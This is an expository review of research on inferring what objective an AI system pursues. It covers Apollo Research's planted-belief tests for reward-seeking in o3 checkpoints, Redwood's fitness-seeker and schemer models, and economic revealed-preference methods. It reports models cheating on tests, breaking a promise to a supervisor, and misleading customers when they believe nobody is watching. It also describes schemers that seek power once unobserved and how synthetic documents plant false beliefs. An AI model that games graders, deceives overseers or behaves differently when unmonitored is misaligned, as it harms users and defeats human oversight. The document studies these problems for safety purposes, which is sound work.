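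To be reward-seeking, a model must represent the grader and act on its beliefs about the grader. A model can earn a high reward without doing either. In an OpenAI experiment, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. It had no concept of a grader, so it was not reward-seeking. Similarly, a language model that has simply learned to skip difficult tests is cheating, but it may not be thinking about who is scoring it.

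Sometimes a model's written reasoning reveals its objective. The researchers asked a late checkpoint of o3 (a copy of OpenAI's reasoning model saved partway through training) for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4 after reasoning that it should satisfy the grader. But models can also act on beliefs about a grader without writing them down. In tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

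Apollo Research therefore measures how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. The result would still fit the kind of reversed account that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, but it would show what the model will do when the grader changes.

### Why the prompt is a poor place for the test

The easiest way to change a model's belief about the grader is to state the new belief in the prompt. The researchers tried this with short Python programming tasks. In each prompt, they told the model that the grader preferred one coding style and that another party preferred the opposite, and in a second version they swapped the two preferences. The choice of style did not affect whether the code worked.

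When a model was instructed to serve one particular party, the method correctly identified that party. It also detected some reward-seeking in ordinary o3 checkpoints. But the effect depended heavily on details of the prompt. When the user's message contained the preferences, OpenAI's later model GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. Adding one line that mentioned a "subtle bug", which tends to make models reason about a task's real purpose, turned these into gaps of 9 and 5 points against the grader.

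One reason is that the claims are false and often implausible, so a model may not believe them. Another is that an explicit conflict looks like a test. GPT-5.5 wrote in one transcript, "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?" A reward-seeker that suspects a trap may side with the developers because it expects the real grader to reward that.

Apollo Research also rejects the prompt method because it did not show reward-seeking rising between an early and a late o3 checkpoint. With the preferences in the user's message, the grader's advantage over OpenAI's leadership fell from 50 points to 48, while its advantage over users rose from 56 to 69. When the preferences were in other parts of the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. This objection holds only if reward-seeking did rise, which is what the researchers wanted to find out. The late checkpoint also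 follows instructions less reliably in general, which would shrink its gaps whatever it was pursuing. The method's sensitivity to a single line of the prompt is better evidence against it.

### Planting a belief

Synthetic document finetuning changes a model's beliefs through further training. The model reads thousands of invented documents set in a world where some claim is true, and afterwards tends to act as though it were. The procedure has four steps:

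1. The researchers write a description of a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with single quotation marks.
2. A language model extracts individual facts from the description.
3. It expands these facts into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
4. The researchers train the model under study to predict the text of these documents, as in its original training.

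In one of the documents, a screencast script, code in the grader's preferred style passes 96% of quality checks. In another, a speaker at a company meeting quotes OpenAI's chief executive on the importance of double quotation marks. The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how an AI model responds. If they described a response, the model could copy it, and a change in its code would not be evidence of whose approval it was optimising for.

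The researchers used three choices of style: single or double quotation marks, a one-line list comprehension or an equivalent longer loop, and code that handles errors or stops on an error. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European Union law, which should matter little to a model writing code.

### Belief transfer and opposed pairs

At first, the researchers planted a belief about one party at a time. When they tried this on models they had trained to please a known party, behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. Apollo Research calls this belief transfer. A well-meaning model could do the same, for example by inferring that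 users probably like whatever the grader rewards.

The exponential choice rule used for the two coding agents shows why this ruins the measurement. Suppose the log-odds that a model uses style f are

b + w_G·g + w_D·d

Here b is the model's own preference for the style, and w_G and w_D are the weights it puts on pleasing the grader and the developers. The number g is 1 if the model believes the grader prefers f and −1 if it believes the opposite, and d is the same for the developers. Planting opposite beliefs about the grader in two copies of the model should produce a difference of 2w_G. But if each copy concludes that the developers agree with the grader, d changes with g, and the difference is 2w_G + 2w_D. A model that cares only about the developers would then look like a reward-seeker. Documents about the developers' preferences would produce the same difference.

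The solution is to teach one copy of the model that the grader prefers f and the developers prefer its opposite, ¬f, and to teach another copy the reverse. The model's own preference, b, cancels out when we subtract one copy's result from the other's. The difference is 2w_G − 2w_D, which is positive only if the grader matters more to the model than the developers do.

Apollo Research defines the log-odds gap for a style f as

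Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f)

where R(G_f, D_¬f) is the rate at which the model uses f after learning that the grader prefers f and the other party prefers ¬f, and logit converts that rate to log-odds. Log-odds make it possible to compare styles that are rare with styles that are common. A rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about five and adds 1.65 to the gap, while a rise from 48% to 52% adds only 0.16. To avoid infinite values when a rate is 0% or 100%, the researchers calculate each rate as if they had seen one additional success and one additional failure.

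The same experiment could show whether Agent 1 cares about the visible tests themselves or about whoever scores its work. One copy of the agent would learn that the grader counts only visible tests while the developers want hidden tests to pass, and another copy would learn the reverse. The rates below are invented to show the pattern each objective would produce in conflict cases.

| What the agent follows | Rate of V patches if the grader counts V and the developers want H | Rate of V patches if the grader counts H and the developers want V | Log-odds gap |
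|---|---|---|---|
| The visible tests | 92% | 92% | 0 |
| The grader | 92% | 30% | 3.3 |
| The developers | 30% | 92% | −3.3 |

The gap could also be zero because the agent gives the grader and the developers equal weight, or because the documents did not change its beliefs.

### Models with a known target

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a different party. For each version, they collected examples in which the model acted for its party and rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared to be its own goal. Before planting any beliefs, they asked each model whom it served and gave it new tasks in which the parties disagreed.

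| Trained to please | Named that party when asked | Acted for that party in new tasks | Whom the opposed documents showed it favouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 99% | 67% | The grader, on all four sets of coding tasks |
| OpenAI's leadership | 94% | 70% | The leadership, on all four sets |
| Users | 82% | 72% | Users on short Python tasks, but the grader slightly over users on the other three sets |

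The method therefore consistently identified two of the three targets. Apollo Research attributes the exception to the model rather than the measurement. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and training it to please users shifted the gap towards users on all four sets of tasks, though not always far enough to reverse it. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a change in the gap is easier to interpret than the gap itself.

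Planting beliefs also weakened the trait the researchers wanted to measure. Afterwards, the models acted for their target party in only 37–46% of the new tasks, still about three times as often as for either of the other parties. The researchers acknowledge that the models received relatively little training, which may have given them only a superficial preference. A tendency that develops over a long training run could be harder to detect.

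### What happened to o3 during training

The researchers then tested four checkpoints from an o3 training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of parties, style and direction. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each other party grew between the first and last checkpoints. The gaps among the other parties changed much less.

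The increase was clear on short Python tasks but uneven elsewhere. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, for example, the researchers estimated only a 17% probability that the grader's advantage over users had grown.

The controls make it unlikely, but not impossible, that the model had simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. If a model becomes three times as sensitive to every party, a gap of 1 becomes 3, while a gap near zero stays near zero.

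Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model could finish a programming task only with a restricted editing tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise and the log-odds gaps calculated from those rates.

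| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so reading them did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty led one copy to keep its promise in 91% of cases, even though it had also learned that the company's leadership wanted the task finished. An evaluator who saw only this copy could easily conclude that it valued keeping its word.

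In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a clear example, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the tests would fail if it kept its promise, wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor," and used the tool anyway.

In a second situation, where the model had to falsify a regulatory report to avoid bad consequences, the planted beliefs again made little difference to the early checkpoint and a large difference to the late one. As an unintended side effect, both versions of the documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before, probably because they brought honesty to mind. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate alone.

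### After training that rewarded cheating

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had separately trained two models on coding tasks in which they could earn the reward by editing the tests, and both learned to cheat. Apollo Research planted opposed beliefs in the trained and original versions of these models, then measured how often they used comprehensions. The grader's average advantage over the three other parties rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b after the training that rewarded cheating, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

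The difference between the models matches Redwood's earlier, independent impression that gpt-oss-120b took to cheating faster and reasoned about reward more openly. The planted documents never mentioned editing tests. Learning only to edit tests would not explain why the model changed how it builds lists, which suggests that the training produced a more general tendency to follow the grader.

### Does the model remember both beliefs?

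The formula for opposed pairs assumes that a model holds both planted beliefs equally firmly. If the model remembers what the grader wants but has only a vague idea of what the developers want, the gap will favour the grader even when it cares equally about both.

The evidence on this point is mixed. When asked directly, the o3 checkpoints nearly always recalled the grader's preference and usually recalled the other party's. While writing code, however, they almost never mentioned any party except the grader in their reasoning. The late checkpoint also mentioned the planted facts more often than the early one.

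Recall was worst in the version of gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After learning that EU law prefers comprehensions and the leadership prefers loops, it gave the right answer about EU law only 27% of the time. Training on the EU documents alone raised this to 100%, so the model could learn the fact from them. In a separate run, 18% of the answers about EU law recalled both preferences correctly and then gave the leadership's preference anyway. Apollo Research concludes that the model's loyalties cause the poor recall. That explanation fits the 18%, but another 33% of the answers attributed the wrong preference to EU law, which looks more like a mistaken belief than a choice.

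The researchers tested whether better recall explained the rise in o3 by repeating the analysis on only the transcripts in which the model mentioned a planted preference correctly and got none wrong. The grader's advantage still grew, but this filter left very little data from the early checkpoint, at most 1.1% of its transcripts on each of the ten task sets added for the o3 tests. Among responses of similar length, the late checkpoint was also more sensitive to the grader than the early one, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

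The documents could bias the results if those about the grader were more convincing. The researchers matched them for length and number, and gave them a similar tone and structure. Any remaining bias would affect every checkpoint, so it would not explain a rise during training unless the grader documents became relatively more convincing to later checkpoints. When asked to rate the documents' realism on a 20-point scale, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower scores to the documents about each of the four parties. This is weak evidence, because a model's rating of a document may not reflect how much it absorbs from training on it.

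### What a preference for the grader can mean

Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Both follow the grader while it is watching. They could behave very differently once the grader has no power over them, because a model that was only protecting another goal would no longer have a reason to please it.

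Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes further possibilities. An AI system might care about having each of its actions reinforced instead of its total reward on a task, or it might want developers to deploy it, regardless of how much reward it gets. Such a system could also choose to satisfy the grader in these experiments, since doing so would usually serve its purpose. Theories about which motivations training favours could support some of these possibilities over others, but the gap alone is not enough to tell them apart.

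A preference for the grader over three other parties also does not show that the grader matters most to the model. OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, which the researchers did not include, and it might have influenced the model more than any of the parties they tested.

The results apply most directly to short programming problems, which made up most of the researchers' tasks. A model may think about graders when it writes code, because its training rewarded it for passing tests, but rarely in conversation. The researchers measured the increase over training in a single run of one model. If another model showed no gap, the result would be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to revise their documents and training methods many times before the planted beliefs reliably affected behaviour.

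### Later work with planted beliefs

Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, used planted beliefs to study what a model does when it thinks nobody is checking. One of the researchers had also worked on the reward-seeking study. They gave Redwood's reward-seeking version of gpt-oss-120b the role of a sales assistant for a fitness company that sends its renewal notice a week after the cancellation deadline. A customer about to pay asks whether there is anything they should know.

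The model did not mention this problem 9% of the time when the prompt included a notice that nobody was saving the conversations, and 33% of the time after it had also read documents that made such notices credible. Without the notice, the rate stayed at about 1% or below. The prompt described how developers monitor and retrain models but did not give the model a goal, so the tendency to mislead came from its earlier training.

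Haroen and colleagues used two controls to test whether the new training had created this tendency instead of revealing it. The same procedure had no such effect on the original gpt-oss-120b, and documents on an unrelated subject did not significantly increase the reward-seeking model's misbehaviour. But they found the reward-seeking model difficult to work with, because its reward-seeking tended to fade as they trained it on the documents and its behaviour fluctuated from one stage of training to the next. Training on synthetic documents also often damaged models' reasoning, so the researchers added a further training step to limit the damage. They treat an increase in misbehaviour as evidence of a hidden tendency, but not the lack of an increase as evidence against one.

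A more basic concern is that planted beliefs may be too shallow to act like real ones. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents in which cheating on coding tasks is acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses. The model then defended this view under questioning and approved of its own cheating. Next, they rewarded it for cheating, which is known to make models misbehave in unrelated ways. If the model had believed that cheating was acceptable, this training should not have had that effect. But it misbehaved more than models that had never read the documents. Putting the same idea in the prompt during training did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

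Documents that linked cheating to particular ethical views did influence what the model learned later, when the model had not previously associated those views with cheating. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents are better at creating new associations than at overriding old ones. Their experiments test the effects of later training, whereas Apollo Research measures behaviour immediately after planting a belief, so they do not directly contradict the o3 results. They do suggest more caution about the honesty experiment than about the coding styles, because a model may well have a prior belief about whether OpenAI's leadership wants it to lie but probably has none about which quotation marks the leadership prefers.

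## Whether there is a single objective to find

The methods described so far look for one objective behind all of an agent's choices. But an agent may have a collection of habits, each of which controls its behaviour in some situations. For example, Agent 1 picks the V patch in 92% of conflict cases. Nine in ten of those cases might be new features, where it picks the V patch 99% of the time, and one in ten might be security fixes, where it does so only 29% of the time. The average is still 92%. If Agent 1 picks the better patch on 98% of ordinary tasks of both kinds, the maximum entropy calculation gives these weights:

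| | V patch chosen in conflict cases | Weight on V | Weight on H |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | 92% | 3.17 | 0.72 |
| New features | 99% | 4.24 | −0.35 |
| Security fixes | 29% | 1.50 | 2.39 |

The combined weights describe neither kind of work. An evaluator who used them to predict a month of security fixes would expect the V patch in 92% of conflict cases but see it in 29%.

One could still describe Agent 1 as having a single objective, such as "pass the visible tests on new features and the hidden tests on security fixes". But an objective with enough such clauses can fit any behaviour, so the useful test is whether a reasonably short one keeps predicting the agent's choices when the situation changes.

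### Why reward need not become the goal

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target of agents trained by reinforcement learning. His argument concerns policy gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms. These algorithms strengthen whatever computations led a neural network to rewarded actions, so the network need not represent the reward.

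Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever an AI system puts trash in a bin. At those moments the system's network is working out where the trash is and how to pick it up, so each press strengthens those computations. Later, the system learns what the button does and could press it itself, but its training has given it no tendency to do so, because thoughts about the button have never led to a reward. It may even avoid the button, since less trash would reach the bin if it became a button-presser.

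Evolution selected people for genetic fitness without making them try to maximize it. Turner uses this example against the common reply that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects agents for high reward. Selection for reward also favours anything that always accompanies reward, as running to the right did in CoinRun.

Some algorithms provably find the policy with the highest reward eventually, but the proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action. Real agents don't explore that thoroughly. For example, someone who never tries cocaine never has the experience that would make it a habit, however rewarding it would have been.

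If Turner is right, an agent's choices depend on which computations training happened to strengthen, and in which situations. Inverse reinforcement learning would still return a reward function, but that function may not correspond to anything inside the agent.

### Objections to Turner's argument

Critics replied that graders make mistakes. When they do, a policy that predicts what the grader will reward gets more reward than one that simply does the task, so training should come to favour it. Turner doubts that training would find such a policy if the network does not represent reward to begin with. But language models learned to represent the meanings of words without being able to do so at the start, so training can evidently build new computations.

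The argument also applies to only some algorithms. Some agents choose actions by predicting how much reward each will bring, which makes reward much more likely to be their target. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

Turner has since also conceded that language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward-optimizing agents more likely, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce them spontaneously. On this view, nearly all the "reward hacking" seen so far consists of finding unintended solutions, such as hard-coding the expected answers, rather than trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake.

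Recent evidence makes that distinction harder to rely on. Late in its training, o3 became more responsive to what it believed the grader wanted. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* reports that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to reward-hack because doing so increases their score. Neither result refutes Turner's prediction, because neither shows a model tampering with the reward signal itself. But they suggest that some models have aims connected with scoring, rather than just a set of tricks that happened to score well.

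### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research developed the behavioural selection model, in which the same process can produce reward-seeking or a collection of habits. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside an AI system that affects what the system does, perhaps only in certain contexts. A pattern's influence is how much the system's choices would change without it. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions the system expects to bring about a particular result.

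Training strengthens or weakens patterns according to the behaviour they cause. The model predicts which patterns will have influence after training in four steps:

1. Draw a diagram of what causes what. For a coding agent, passing tests and pleasing a reward model (an AI system that scores answers) both raise reward, and reward increases the influence of the patterns that led to it.
2. Work out which actions each candidate motivation would favour during training.
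3. Follow the diagram to see how much those actions increase the motivation's own influence.
4. Combine the result with how likely the motivation was to arise in the first place, much as Bayes' rule combines a likelihood with a prior.

The motivation that developers intend often does poorly in the third step. An agent that wants its code to work gives up reward whenever a test is wrong or the reward model has a pointless preference. Three other families of motivation give up nothing:

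| Family | What the system pursues | Why it earns the highest reward in training | What it may do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Reward, or something else closely tied to keeping its influence | This is its aim, or leads directly to it | Go on satisfying whatever seems to be scoring it |
| Schemers | A long-term goal for which it needs influence after training | High reward protects that influence | Seek power once it has the opportunity |
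| Kludges | A mixture of aims, each suited to part of the training | Together, the aims cover every training task | Depends on which aims the new situation brings out |

Systems from all three families could therefore earn the same training scores. They behave differently later because their aims require different actions once the opportunities change.

### Why varied training may favour general aims

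The fourth step must distinguish between families that tie on the third. A kludge does badly on unfamiliar tasks because it has no suitable habit for them. A system that can work out what the grader wants has an advantage on these tasks.

A simplified calculation shows how this could matter. Let p be the share of attempts in which a system reasons about reward, s its success rate in those attempts, and l its success rate when it relies on habits specific to the task. Its average success is

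p·s + (1 − p)·l

Suppose that p is 1%, s is 80% and l is 60%. Training adjusts the log-odds of p and l in proportion to how much a small change in each would raise the average:

push on reasoning about reward = p(1 − p)(s − l) = 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2 ≈ 0.002
push on task-specific habits = (1 − p)·l(1 − l) = 0.99 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.24

The push on the habits is about 120 times as strong as the push on reward-seeking, so the habits may catch up before reward-seeking spreads. But if reasoning about reward carries over fully from one task to another and the habits don't carry over at all, the two pushes would be equal at 120 tasks, and reward-seeking would have the advantage with more. Real habits carry over to some extent, and developers who use only a few kinds of reward could still end up with a kludge that has one aim for each kind.

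There are many more possible long-term goals than ways of seeking reward, which makes schemers more likely. However, a schemer also has to reason that high reward will serve its goal, and it might gradually stop doing so if training never requires this extra step.

### Fitness-seekers and honest tests

In 2026 work for Redwood Research, Mallen proposes an experiment called an honest test. Developers truthfully offer an AI system a high reward for doing something harmful or useless, for instance by giving it full control of its own training inside an isolated container. A system that cares only about reward on the current task should accept, even if it knows the developers will then retrain it. A system that wants to keep its influence should refuse, because accepting would reveal its aim.

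A schemer would probably also refuse the offer, as would a system with the aims its developers intended. The test can therefore expose a simple reward-seeker but cannot show that a system that refuses is safe. It also works only if the system believes the offer. If developers retrain every system that accepts, they may end up with one that has learned to distrust such offers or to hide what it wants.

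Motives may also be mixed. A system motivated mostly by reward and slightly by long-term power would still accept the offer, because the immediate gain is larger. But the smaller motive could matter when the system can gain power without giving up much reward. Redwood Research also distinguishes systems that always act as if they might be in training from those whose reward-seeking weakens as they become confident that training is over. An evaluator could accurately measure every motive of the second kind of system during testing and still mispredict how it behaves in use.

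Motives can change after testing too. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that one copy of a system might develop an ambitious goal and pass it to other copies through shared memory. It cites the period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X as an example of a trait spreading this way.

Mallen considers reflection the most important omission from the behavioural selection model. An AI system might think about its aims and revise them, and this could shape its motivations more than training does. The model also omits culture, which Mallen notes accounts for much of what people want today. The basic model leaves out developers who test a system and change its training in response. The order of events could also matter. If training penalizes one form of cheating early on, the system may never try a subtler form that would have been rewarded. If such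 accidents have a large effect, the model won't predict motivations well.

### Testing whether any objective fits

Economists have a way to check whether some stable objective could explain a set of choices without first guessing what it is. The data are purchases made at different prices. In this example, a shopper buys coffee and tea on two days:

| | Price of a coffee | Price of a tea | Basket bought | Its cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
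|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 coffee, 3 teas | $7 | $5 |
| Day 2 | $2 | $1 | 3 coffees, 1 tea | $7 | $5 |

On day 1 the shopper could have bought the day 2 basket and had $2 left for another tea. If more is always better, the shopper must strictly prefer the day 1 basket. By the same reasoning, the day 2 purchase shows a strict preference for the day 2 basket, so no fixed ranking of baskets can explain both purchases.

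The general rule, called the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), applies to chains of choices of any length. If a chain shows that basket A is at least as good as basket B, the shopper must never buy B when A costs less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938 and gives the central theorem, which Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. Afriat's theorem states that a finite set of purchases fits a well-behaved utility function if and only if it satisfies GARP. "Well-behaved" means that more is better and that the function is concave, so extra units never become more valuable as the shopper gets more of everything.

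The theorem turns the search for an objective into a set of inequalities. For each purchase i, the observer looks for a utility level U_i and a positive number λ_i, the value of an extra dollar, such that for every other purchase j

U_j ≤ U_i + λ_i · (cost of basket j at day i's prices − cost of basket i at day i's prices)

For the coffee and tea, this gives U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂. Adding the inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

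Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. If prices stay the same while the shopper's budget grows, any way of spending the whole budget passes, because no basket bought on the larger budget was affordable on the smaller one. Someone who spends half the budget on coffee and half on tea out of habit also passes, because those choices maximize the number of coffees multiplied by the number of teas, whether or not the shopper has that aim. Even when a real objective produced the choices, other objectives usually fit them too, as in inverse reinforcement learning.

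### Are language models consistent?

Early tests asked language models to divide small budgets. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites such studies from 2023 and 2024, including one of GPT by Chen and colleagues, as showing that models can choose rationally in simple tasks. These studies covered only a few situations.

Mazeika and colleagues tried a much broader range. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has a utility that varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x):

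P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns the difference into a probability.

Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, the probability of a cycle (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x) fell below 1%. Random choices would produce a cycle 25% of the time. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

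Each question was asked with its two options in both orders, and the answers were combined. This keeps a preference for the first option from affecting the ranking, but a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent between all outcomes. The method therefore treats some effects of presentation as uncertainty about what the model prefers.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured such effects directly. They asked 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, to choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. Each model answered with a single letter. A language model picks each piece of text by applying the exponential rule to its internal scores instead of to utilities, so the rule is exactly right here. But the scores can change even when the options' values don't. In the results below,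 1 is a perfect score.

| Test | Range across the 12 models |
|---|---|
| Prefers an investment with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for every model |
| Ranks three investments without a cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Treats two identical investments alike | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Keeps the same odds between two investments when a clearly worse third is added | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The last test matters for inverse reinforcement learning because, under the exponential rule, a third option should not affect the odds between the other two. In these models, a third option often changed the strength of a preference but mostly left the ranking the same.

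Buchanan and Foster also trained one model, Llama 3.1 8B, to have a particular level of risk aversion. The target was 0.0045 and the measured value was 0.00456, on a scale where the 12 models ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. This shows that the method can recover a preference when training has installed a consistent one, at least for choices between investments. The models they tested are now old, and the single-letter format gave them no chance to reason before answering.

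Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a similar problem with amounts of money. They gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If a model estimates that someone would pay up to $200 for one room and $150 for another, it should also estimate that the second must be $50 cheaper than the first to be equally attractive. The models' answers to the two kinds of question often disagreed by large amounts, and averaging repeated answers did not remove the disagreement. These were judgements about someone else's preferences, so they don't show directly that the models' own preferences are inconsistent.

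Other recent work supports the finding that rankings are fairly stable. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models on four subjects, including animals and government policy. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. As the title suggests, however, a preference that shows up in such questions need not motivate the model in other tasks. The way researchers ask can also affect the results. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares the values that models state with those their choices reveal, uses five wordings for each stated preference to reduce the influence of any one wording. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cautions that results from revealed-preference tests vary with the prompt, the model and its version, and the subject.

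These studies support claims about the order of a model's preferences more than claims about their strength. For example, Mazeika and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated such rates by fitting utility to the logarithm of the number of lives, so modest errors in utility become large errors in the rate. If the slope of the curve is 1, an error of 0.7 doubles or halves the rate. The weights of 3.17 and 0.72 for Agent 1 are also claims about strength, and would be unreliable if its preferences shifted with presentation in the same way.

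### An objective as a local summary

An objective can be useful even if it only roughly describes the agent. Mallen treats motivations as a way to predict what an AI system will do, without claiming that any part of the system corresponds to them. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* similarly attributes to current models a fairly general tendency to seek the appearance of success, and various more specific bad habits. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls their misaligned behaviour "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

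Such a summary needs to state which kinds of task it covers. "Agent 1 mostly wants to pass the visible tests" is accurate for new features and wrong for security fixes. An evaluator can look for the boundary by fitting separate weights to each kind of task and checking whether they predict new choices better than the combined weights do. In the example, 100 tasks would include about 30 conflict cases. If the separate and combined explanations started out equally probable, those cases would typically make the separate one about 150 times as probable as the combined one, provided the evaluator had recorded which tasks were security fixes.

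## Whether a low score shows a mistake or a different aim

Agent 2 passes the visible tests on only 58.4% of tasks, although it can see them and could always submit the patch that passes them. Unless it is holding back on purpose because someone is measuring it, it either chooses badly or has a different aim. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an agent's choices alone can't distinguish these two explanations. Economists have worked out which additional assumptions would distinguish them, and have applied those assumptions to judges and forecasters.

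### Dominance and trade-offs

One option dominates another if it scores higher on every metric the agent might care about. No objective that rises with those metrics can favour the dominated option, whatever weight it gives to each. An agent that knows its options and still picks the dominated one has either made a mistake or is pursuing something those metrics don't measure.

Suppose an agent can choose among four patches, and there are 100 visible tests and 100 hidden ones:

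| Patch | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 75 |
| C | 60 | 85 |
| D | 70 | 70 |

B dominates D, so no weights on the two sets of tests explain a choice of D. A choice of B fits any weights that make a visible test worth from 0.5 to 1.5 hidden tests. The upper limit holds because an agent that chooses B over A gives up 10 visible tests to gain 15 hidden ones. The lower limit holds because an agent that chooses B over C gives up 10 hidden tests to gain 20 visible ones.

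If we add a fifth patch that passes 68 visible tests and 78 hidden ones, none of the other four dominates it, but no weights make it the best choice. It beats B only if a visible test is worth at most 0.25 hidden tests, and it beats C only if a visible test is worth at least 0.875. Yet an agent that needed at least 65 visible passes and 76 hidden ones would choose this patch, since it is the only one that meets both requirements. We can call the choice a mistake only if we assume that the agent maximizes a weighted sum of the two metrics.

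If Agent 2 had always submitted the patch that passes the visible tests, it would have scored 100% on V and 70% on H. It scored 58.4% and 71.0%, giving up 41.6 points on V for one point on H. If it did this knowingly, a point on H must be worth at least 41.6 points on V to it. That would fit the maximum entropy calculation, which gave V a weight of zero. But if Agent 2 had scored 69% on H, the alternative would have beaten it on both metrics, and no weights would have explained its behaviour. Over 1,000 tasks, luck alone typically moves a score of this size by about 1.4 points, so an evaluator could not tell from these scores whether Agent 2 has an extreme preference or is choosing badly.

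B also stops dominating D if D is much shorter and the agent prefers short patches. An observer who considers more possible aims can prove fewer choices to be mistakes.

### Bail judges in New York

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, judges are supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant won't appear in court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used this unusually clear standard for what judges should aim for to look for mistakes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, notes that many other comparisons rely on experiments with lay volunteers.

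Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. It used a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record to predict whether they would fail to appear in court. They tested it on 110,938 cases it had not seen. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants the algorithm rated the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear, compared with 15.2% of all released defendants.

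Judges who tolerate a lot of risk might have knowingly released high-risk defendants. To check, the researchers compared strict judges with lenient ones, which they could do because cases reach judges more or less at random. If judges agree about who is risky and differ only in how much risk they accept, stricter judges should start by jailing the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges release. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have made all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group. Stricter judges as a whole jailed 13.0 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 percentage points.

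The researchers also simulated what would happen if the algorithm decided every case:

| | Defendants jailed | Defendants who are released and fail to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 26.4% | 11.3% |
| Algorithm, jailing as many people | 26.4% | 8.5% |
| Algorithm, allowing as many failures | 15.4% | 11.3% |

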